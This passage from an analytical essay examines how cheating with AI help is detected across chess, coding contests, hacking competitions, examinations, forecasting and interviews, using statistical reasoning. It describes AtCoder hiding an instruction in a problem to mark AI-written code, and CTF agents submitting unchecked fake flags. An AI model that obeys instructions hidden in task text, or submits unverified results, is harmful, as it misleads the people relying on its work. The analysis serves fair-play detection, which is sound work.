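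An anonymous survey can reach cheats who haven't been caught. To protect respondents further, the survey can ask whether they cheat and have each person toss a coin in private, answering "yes" after heads and truthfully after tails, so nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission. If a share $y$ of all answers are "yes," the share of cheats is $2y - 1$, so 51% would imply that 2% cheat. The coin adds so much noise that, with 10,000 respondents, the standard error is one percentage point, half as large as the estimate. Reducing it to 0.2 points would take 250,000 respondents, which a site with Chess.com's membership could plausibly recruit.

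A site can test its rulings with a blind audit. An outside reviewer receives, say, 500 closed accounts and 500 open ones of similar strength, with the names removed and no indication of which are closed. If the reviewer would clear 25 of the closed accounts, up to 5% of closures may be wrong. If the reviewer would close 15 of the open ones, the site may be missing cheats. But about ten of those 15 would be mistakes if the reviewer wrongly flags 2% of honest accounts, so the audit also needs some games played under supervision to measure the reviewer's error rate. The site could publish the audit without revealing any detection method.

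### Whether cheating drives players away

In its January update, Chess.com reported about 800,000 more monthly players than in December. Dividing closures by their share of active users gives about 28 million users in December and 29 million in January, which is consistent with that increase. Cheating therefore did not cause a net loss of players that month, even though the site closed a larger share of accounts.

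This is still very weak evidence that cheating does no damage. If 200,000 people had left because of cheating while a million joined, the total would have risen by the same 800,000. People may take up chess in January for reasons unrelated to fair play, and new accounts opened by banned cheats may count as new players.

Comparisons over longer periods are no more reliable. Chess.com earlier reported closing about 300 of every 100,000 active accounts a month. If it closed 100,000 accounts a month at that rate, it had about 33 million active accounts, more than in January 2026. The company may have since lost players or changed how it counts active accounts.

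The site could get a much better answer from its own records. New players meet cheats largely by chance, so it could compare those who met a later-banned opponent in their first 20 games with those of similar strength who did not. Suppose that 60% of 100,000 players who met no cheat are still active after three months, compared with 58% of 100,000 who met one. The two-point gap would be nine times its standard error, too large to be luck. The site would have to count only players who finished all 20 games, since those who stay longer have more chances to meet a cheat.

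The same study should cover players accused of cheating. The chamber in Kramnik's case found that at least one player had withdrawn from competition after public suspicion, and participation totals don't distinguish players who leave because of false accusations from those who leave because of cheaters.

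## Applying the lessons to coding contests, examinations and other competitions

Organisers of coding contests, examinations and forecasting tournaments now have the problem chess sites have had for two decades. Methods developed for games can help only under certain conditions.

### The conditions that make detection possible

A statistical test for cheating needs many scored decisions from each person, especially if the person received only a little help. It also needs a trusted reference for the best answer, such as Stockfish in chess.

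A long, up-to-date personal record shows how well someone performs without help. Bans are harder to escape when a new identity is hard to obtain, and organizers who control the device or the room can detect help that barely affects the statistics.

| Competition | Scored decisions per person | Reference for the best answer | Personal record | Cost of a new identity | Control of device or room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
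| Online chess | About 25 tested moves a game | Stockfish | Often hundreds of games | Low on free sites | Only in some prize events |
| Online poker | Thousands of hands, each very noisy | Solvers, which mix their actions | Long for regulars | High where sites check documents | Scans of the player's computer |
| Rocket League | Continuous steering and jumping | None | Long for regulars | Low | Anti-cheat software on PC |
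| Online coding contest | About six problems | Tests show that code works, not who wrote it | Months or years of submissions | Low | None |
| Online hacking competition | A few dozen answers, shared by a team | Answers are right or wrong | Short, and teams change | Low | None |
| Online examination | Perhaps 60 questions | An answer key, if questions are multiple choice | One or a few sittings | High | Camera and screen |
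| Remote job interview | A handful of spoken answers | None | None | Moderate | A video call |
| Forecasting tournament | 100 to 300 questions a season | The outcome, weeks or months later | Long for regulars | Low | None |

If these conditions matter, we would expect coding sites to catch people who submit AI work far above their own level, but to miss those who take one idea from it. Examination boards, which know who their candidates are but not how able they are, would move to test centres. Organisers with neither long records nor a supervised venue would stop trying to tell people from programs, and would either allow AI openly or make winning worth less. Anyone making these predictions in late 2026 already knows much of what happened, so the cases that contradict them are the most informative.

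### How much evidence one contest supplies

Take an invented contestant whose chances of solving the six problems in a coding contest are 99%, 95%, 80%, 50%, 10% and 1%. The expected number of solved problems is 3.35, with a standard deviation of 0.75. If an AI system solves all six, the gain is 2.65 problems. The sample-size formula used for chess moves, with contests in place of moves, gives the number needed for an expected z-score of 5:

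$$n = \left(\frac{5 \times 0.75}{2.65}\right)^2 \approx 2$$

An exact calculation gives a consistent result. Without cheating, the contestant would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of solving all six problems in one contest, and about a 1 in 7 million chance of doing so in two consecutive contests.

Now suppose the contestant asks for help only with the fourth problem, which they have a 50% chance of solving alone. The gain is half a problem per contest, and the same formula gives 56 contests.

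Suppose a candidate taking a 60-question examination would get 60% right alone and 95% with an AI system answering everything. The difference per question is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so 49 questions are enough to detect the AI use. If the candidate uses AI for only ten questions, all of which they would have got wrong, detection takes 216 questions.

| | Coding contest, 6 problems | Examination, 60 questions | Chess season, 60 games |
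|---|---|---|---|
| Full help | AI solves everything | AI answers everything, 95% correctly | Engine chooses every move, 80% matching the investigator's |
| Needed for a z-score of 5 | 2 contests | 49 questions, or one examination | 69 moves, or 3 games |
| Partial help | One problem at the contestant's own level | Ten questions | One move per game |
| Needed for a z-score of 5 | 56 contests | 216 questions, or nearly 4 examinations | 3,906 moves, or 156 games |

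By this count, coding contests are no worse than chess, but the evidence builds up more slowly. A chess player who plays five quick games a day finishes 156 in about a month, while 56 weekly contests take more than a year. By then, as in chess, the contestant's rating would have risen to reflect the help.

Cheating looks easiest to detect in the examination only because the calculation assumes that the examiners already know the candidate's true level is 60%. For a first-time candidate, they know only how ability varies among all candidates. If that spread has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, about one honest candidate in 65 would score 57 out of 60 or better. Such a score is therefore hardly any evidence against a first-time candidate, although it is overwhelming evidence against someone with a known record of 60%.

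A commenter on a post by Um_nik, who coordinates contests on Codeforces, described how a contestant could cheat with only partial help from a chatbot. The contestant uses a phone to ask the chatbot for the idea behind a problem at their own level, then writes the code themselves. The code matches the contestant's usual style and the result matches their rating, so neither gives the site much evidence of cheating. The commenter added that chess cheat-detection methods don't transfer well because a solution is a single text file, while a chess game is a long series of moves.

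### Codeforces bans AI and looks for it afterwards

Codeforces limited the use of AI in its rated rounds in September 2024. The rule, announced by the site's founder, MikeMirzayanov, covers everyone who takes part while a rated contest is running, including people who enter out of competition. The site chose to enforce it through detection because contestants work at home on their own computers.

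Global Round 29 showed that widespread AI use can be obvious from the number of correct solutions to each problem. Problem G, worth 4,500 points, had more than problem F, worth 3,000. Um_nik, who coordinated the round, thought the worst effect was on honest contestants. Many saw the number of solutions, took G for an easy problem and skipped F, so the cheating hurt even people who were not competing with the cheats for a place.

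Most of the suspicious solutions later disappeared from the standings. One commenter thought the site had removed every correct solution by a low-rated participant. Um_nik, who had not taken part in the process, replied unofficially that it had involved "very questionable methods" and perhaps several false positives.

Such a crude rule can still be right most of the time. Suppose 5,000 low-rated people enter and each has a one in 1,000 chance of solving the problem honestly, so about five would solve it. If 300 of them submit correct code, over 98% of those solutions are suspect. But the five honest solvers would lose an unusually good result. Um_nik mentions that some contestants may also have seen the problem before and legitimately reused their old code. The site could ask each of the 300 to explain their solution, which would take far less time than investigating every entrant.

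Individual cases are harder to judge. Vladosiya (2026), writing for the site in March about one contestant's appeal against a ban, said that absolute proof was impossible. Staff cannot see conversations with AI tools, so the submissions are the only reliable data. The site upheld the ban. Its review listed a problem solved in four and a half minutes, a speed that only a few of the site's very best contestants had matched, and code unlike the contestant's usual style. It also listed two apparently connected accounts and earlier cheating.

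The timing and style evidence came without an error rate. Reviewers found it by looking back through three contests entered by someone already banned, and most active contestants would have a few odd submissions in any three contests. Previous cheating is better evidence, though it makes a new offence more likely without proving it. Vladosiya also wrote that the review had asked only whether the original decision could have been incorrect. That puts the burden of proof on the contestant, as FIDE's presumption does above a z-score of 5, but without a published threshold. The stated reason was that cheats would overwhelm the site if it waited for certainty.

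### AtCoder runs out of AI-proof problems

The Japanese site AtCoder began with narrower rules. When it first restricted AI in its beginner contests, AI systems could solve about half the problems, according to its *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC Due to the Rise of Generative AI*. One of the site's principles was that participants should easily be able to tell whether they were breaking a rule.

AtCoder tightened the restrictions in November 2024 with *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC and ARC*. The site reported that AI had not significantly affected ratings overall, but that users were unhappy and enjoyed the contests much less. This is evidence that ratings alone don't fully measure the harm.

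AtCoder left its hardest series, the Grand Contests, open to AI because it planned to set only problems that AI could not solve. The plan failed on 28 September 2025, when an AI system solved the third of a contest's four problems. The contest's administrator, maroonrk (2025), apologised and said that, as far as he knew, only AI systems that required a paid subscription could solve it. He had tried the problems on GPT-5 Pro until he reached its usage limit, but had tested the final wording of the third problem only twice.

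Two failed attempts by an AI system are weak evidence that it can't solve a problem. A system that succeeds on one try in ten fails twice in a row 81% of the time, but if 20 contestants each try it once, there is an 88% chance that at least one gets a solution. An organiser would need about 30 failures in a row to be 95% sure that the success rate is below 10%, and would have to repeat the test with every new model.

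maroonrk kept the contest rated, since the contestants had broken no rule, and banned AI from later ones. AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC* (2025) put the ban into effect in October. It allows AI only for translating the problem with a prescribed request, and restricts internet searches too. The full rules, published by AtCoder (2025), also cover people who enter without a rating at stake.

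In April 2026 a contestant found a hidden instruction in one problem of a beginner contest, apparently intended to make AI-written code carry a recognisable sign (xhsy20231024, 2026, *Atcoder's way to prevent generative AI*). Hardly any honest contestant would produce the sign by accident, so a match is strong evidence of AI use, much like an abnormal reaction to a decoy target in a shooter. The method doesn't need a contestant's rating or personal record. But it catches only people who give the problem text to an AI without checking it, and a trap soon becomes useless once contestants discuss it in public.

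### Separate divisions

AtCoder also runs heuristic contests, in which programs earn points for good answers and nobody is expected to find a perfect one. It long allowed AI in these contests but prohibited automated loops, in which a system repeatedly runs and improves a program. In July 2026, AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) reported that some ordinary chat services now ran such loops in response to a standard request, without being told to, which meant that contestants could break the rule unknowingly.

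AtCoder banned conversational AI from its short heuristic contests starting 29 August. It exempted three named code-completion tools because these contests require a lot of code and the tools respond immediately without working out an approach. In *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026), AtCoder also objects that expensive subscriptions give contestants better models, longer reasoning and more attempts. For long contests, it plans separate Human Only and With AI divisions.

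Separate human and AI divisions remove the temptation to cheat for people who mainly want to use AI, and give the organiser somewhere to send them. They don't make the human division easier to police. Suppose 1,000 people enter, 100 of them want to use AI, and 80 of those choose the AI division. The share of AI users in the human division falls from 10% to about 2%. That helps honest players, but it also makes each flag less reliable. With a detector that catches half of AI users and wrongly flags 1% of the others, the share of flagged entrants who are honest rises from 15% to 47%.

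Advent of Code, an annual series of programming puzzles, removed the reward for speed in 2025 by dropping its global leaderboard after ten years. This year's event has none either (Advent of Code, 2026). Cassel (2025) describes the removal as one of several changes to discourage AI use. On the Advent of Code website, the organiser mentions stress, attacks on the servers and people who went far outside the spirit of the contest. AI use fits the last of these but was not the whole reason. Users can still compare times on private leaderboards, where they are more likely to know each other.

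### AI agents in hacking competitions

In capture-the-flag competitions (CTFs), teams break into practice systems or decode files to find hidden strings called flags, which they submit for points. An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out many steps by itself, can do this too. Nexto needed special software to enter ranked Rocket League matches, but a general agent can read a website and submit answers there as a person would, so it can act as a bot in any competition with a web page.

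Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Shortcut?*, examined six years of records from picoCTF, a student competition run by Carnegie Mellon University. The 2026 event had 14,286 participants in 2,978 teams:

| Measure | Earlier years | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median time until somebody solved a hard challenge | 40 to 340 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Share of hard challenges solved across the field | 5 to 7% | Over 18% |
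| Points between 1st and 50th place | 1,000 to 5,150 | 0 |
| Share of teams ranked 6th to 50th that finished within a day | 0 to 6% | 18% |

The organisers had no direct record of who used AI. They considered easier challenges, leaked answers and stronger entrants, and rejected each as the main cause. They judged that the difficulty had stayed the same. Leaks usually produce late clusters of solutions among weaker teams, but these solutions came within minutes of the start. A stronger field should have improved throughout, but only 41% of returning participants improved their ranking relative to the field after 2023, compared with 84% in the earlier group.

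The last comparison is the weakest, because newcomers who improve a great deal push returning participants down the ranking even if those participants learn as much as ever. The two groups also differ in size and probably in make-up. The times are much more convincing, but they show only that AI changed the competition. A team near the top might have let an agent do everything, or used it to type faster. Kearns and colleagues write that the platform cannot reliably tell people who understand a solution from those who can obtain one.

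Some agents did leave evidence in the logs, which recorded automated scanning of the servers and wrong answers submitted faster than anyone could type them. The organisers disqualified some participants, several of whom protested that they had not meant to cheat. Their agents had found fake flags on outside websites and submitted them without checking. A chess player who copies an engine's move can hardly make this excuse, but someone whose agent does something unexpected might be telling the truth. Organisers can avoid judging intent by making contestants responsible for whatever their software submits.

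The careless agents were the easiest to catch. A more careful one would check its answers before submitting them, so the number caught is weak evidence of how many there were.

Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions and sells security training, chose to admit AI agents openly. Its report, *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, counts 93 labelled agent accounts in 54 teams at its 2026 event for businesses. They made up 2.7% of accounts and earned 4.6% of the points. Seventeen of the top 25 teams had at least one agent account, compared with 16 of the next 75. Strong teams may be quicker to adopt agents, so this does not show that agents caused their high rankings. The count also excludes anyone who consulted a chatbot from an ordinary account.

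The company's results from November 2025 suggest that human skill still mattered. Teams with AI solved 3.2 times as many challenges as human-only teams across the whole field, but only 1.69 times as many among the top 5%. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32. The company trains people, so it has a reason to stress this result, and models have improved a great deal in the year since. In 2026, 15 teams completed every challenge at its business event, up from three the year before.

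LakeCTF, a competition run by students and staff at the Swiss university EPFL, banned all AI, including code completion. It considered allowing only free models or only chat without agents, but wanted a rule that everyone could understand and expected free models to improve. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* states that the organisers will not enforce the ban and will rely on trust, because players use their own machines, could run a model locally, and have always been able to share flags.

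This contradicts the prediction that organisers who cannot detect programs would stop trying to separate them from people. A ban can still work if most players agree with it. LakeCTF's finalists had all asked for something to change, and ten teams met for the 2026 final at EPFL, where others could see them play (EPFL, 2026). The same ban would probably fail in a large anonymous contest with money at stake.

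Others changed the task, as the university competition iCTF did in March 2026 when it introduced challenges about AI agents (ACTION Institute, *Scoreboard from the iCTF 2026*, 2026). Kearns and colleagues suggest keeping global competitions for learning and moving serious comparison to classrooms and local events. *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), by a former member of leading teams, argues that the open format is finished because its scoreboard no longer cleanly measures human skill. The picoCTF ties support this argument for student events, since the top 50 had identical scores and could be separated only by speed.

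### Examination boards return to test centres

Two large examination bodies chose in-person supervision, as expected given the lack of a personal record for each candidate. The Law School Admission Council, which runs the LSAT for North American law schools, moved almost all candidates to test centres from August 2026. ACCA, a global accountancy body, ended remote sittings of its main examinations from March 2026 in countries where it has centres.

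Krinsky reports in *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security* that about 40% of candidates tested remotely, but they accounted for most score holds, in which LSAC delays a result over a possible problem. Even if "most" means just over half, a remote candidate was at least 1.5 times as likely as one in a test centre to have a score held. This is some evidence that remote testing caused more trouble, but scores are held on suspicion, and remote testing may simply produce more odd recordings.

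AI was not LSAC's main concern. In August 2025 Krinsky had written about businesses in mainland China that offered cheating services for almost every standardised test. These services can pass on stolen questions or advise a candidate without using AI. The move therefore fits the prediction about supervision but is weaker evidence about AI.

ACCA's reason was closer to the argument from games. City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears* quotes ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, as saying that cheating systems were "outpacing" the available safeguards. She also said that very few high-stakes examinations still allowed remote sittings. But The Accountant reported that two British accountancy institutes, ICAEW and ICAS, continued to allow some online examinations.

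If many remote candidates had been cheating, results might be expected to fall after the change. They did not:

| ACCA paper | Pass rate, March 2025 | Pass rate, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Taxation | 55% | 53% |
| Financial Reporting | 49% | 50% |
| Performance Management | 42% | 45% |
| Financial Management | 50% | 50% |

The 2025 figures come from OpenTuition's *ACCA pass rates* (2025) and the 2026 figures come from ACCA (2026). PQ Magazine's *The ACCA March pass rates are in* (2026) notes that the Performance Management pass rate was its highest since 2010, and the Audit and Assurance rate fell to its lowest since December 2023.

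These results hardly test the prediction, because ACCA says the vast majority of students already used centres. In the March 2024 results, ACCA (2024) counted 2,243 remote sittings among 33,403 on-demand examinations, or 6.7%. Those were mostly lower-level papers. If the remote share was similar for other papers, and one remote candidate in ten had turned a fail into a pass by cheating, ending the cheating would lower the overall pass rate by 0.7 percentage points, less than most year-to-year changes.

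The LSAT should be a better test, since many more candidates took it remotely. LSAC's *Year To Date American Bar Association 2027 Applicant and Application Counts* (2026) shows that 1,068 applicants had a highest score of 175 to 180 by 28 October 2026, up from 951 a year earlier. Their share of applicants with scores rose from 5.5% to 5.9%. That increase in share is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be chance, but there is no sign of a fall.

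However, the figures use each applicant's highest score, and many of those scores must date from remote tests before August. Early applicants also differ from the rest. LSAC could learn more from people who took the test remotely and then retook it in a centre. If their scores rose less than those of people who used a centre both times, that would suggest the remote scores were inflated. The comparison would have to allow for nerves, and for people who retake the test because their first score was unusually low.

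Centres also exclude some honest candidates. LSAC allows remote testing, with live human monitoring, for people who have a medical need that rules out a centre or who live more than 180 miles from one, according to ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal*. ACCA still offers remote sittings where it has no centre. These exceptions are reasonable, but a cheat has a reason to seek one, so both bodies need to watch how many people claim them.

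### Forecasting tournaments give bots their own contest

In a forecasting tournament, participants assign probabilities to future events and receive scores when the outcomes are known. The forecasting site Metaculus runs separate tournaments for bots, with $50,000 in prizes three times a year (Metaculus, 2026). The yearly prize total is $175,000, including a smaller fortnightly contest (Metaculus, *FutureEval*, 2026).

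The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions in a separate tournament, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that bots could not copy them. Metaculus then combined each side's forecasts and compared the two teams. The bot team's average score against the professionals was −1.25, where zero means equal accuracy, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025.

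The 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the result doesn't show which team was better. Its width implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. If the true gap were 1.25 points, the sample-size formula gives about 840 questions to reach a z-score of 2, which is more than eight tournaments of this size. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether a good forecaster is a person or a program.

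Nine of the ten individual professionals still outscored every bot. A review of eleven analyses (Metaculus, 2026) also placed bots above the public and below the best forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July, several AI systems on another benchmark had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. That comparison relies on human forecasts last collected in 2024, which researchers had to extrapolate.

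Bot use would be easier to detect from copied forecasts than from unusual accuracy. Several bot makers publish their code, so an organiser could run those bots on the same questions and look for a person whose probabilities closely follow one of them, as poker sites look for accounts that play alike. This method fails if the person shifts each number a little or uses a private bot. It also penalises people who reach similar probabilities by reading the same news and reasoning well. Metaculus measures people and bots in separate tournaments, so it does not have to make these judgements, though a person in the human contest can still ask a bot for advice.

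### Free-form answers and job interviews

A chess position usually has a best move, and an examination question usually has a correct answer. Essays, reviews and spoken explanations can be good in many different ways, so there is no list of answers to compare them with, and most of the methods from chess should fail on them.

People who break rules on AI use are sometimes caught even when their work is free-form text. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 reviewers had broken its rules on AI use. These reviewers had to review other papers in return for submitting their own.

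Peer review, though not a contest, meets one of the conditions much better than a coding site does, because a reviewer has a real name, a career and a paper at stake, and cannot simply open another account. The penalty was also severe, since the conference rejected the reviewers' own submissions. The 398 cases do not show how many violations went unnoticed. If the conference misjudged even 1% of those cases, it punished about four innocent reviewers and perhaps their co-authors.

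A remote job interview is about the hardest setting in which to detect cheating. The employer meets a stranger once, hears a handful of free-form answers and sees only what the camera shows. Suppose one candidate in ten reads out answers from an AI system, and interviewers suspect 60% of those candidates and 10% of the others. Among 1,000 candidates they would suspect 150, of whom 90 are honest. An employer who quietly rejected all 150 would mostly be rejecting honest people, who, unlike a banned chess player, would never find out why.

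An employer can interview the final few candidates in person, as chess organisers do with finalists. Kearns and colleagues recommend asking people to explain and demonstrate their reasoning. This works well in person, but over video an AI assistant listening to the call can supply answers to the follow-up questions too.

Employers also have to decide whether AI help is cheating. Chess moves are useful only in chess, but a programmer may use AI all day once hired. An interview without AI then tests a skill the job hardly uses, unless the employer wants to know whether the candidate can spot the AI's mistakes. AtCoder expects that people will rarely write large amounts of code without AI, and is considering letting contestants use only its own AI service, with a fixed allowance for each. An employer could similarly give every candidate the same AI tool and an hour, and watch what they accept,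 question and correct.
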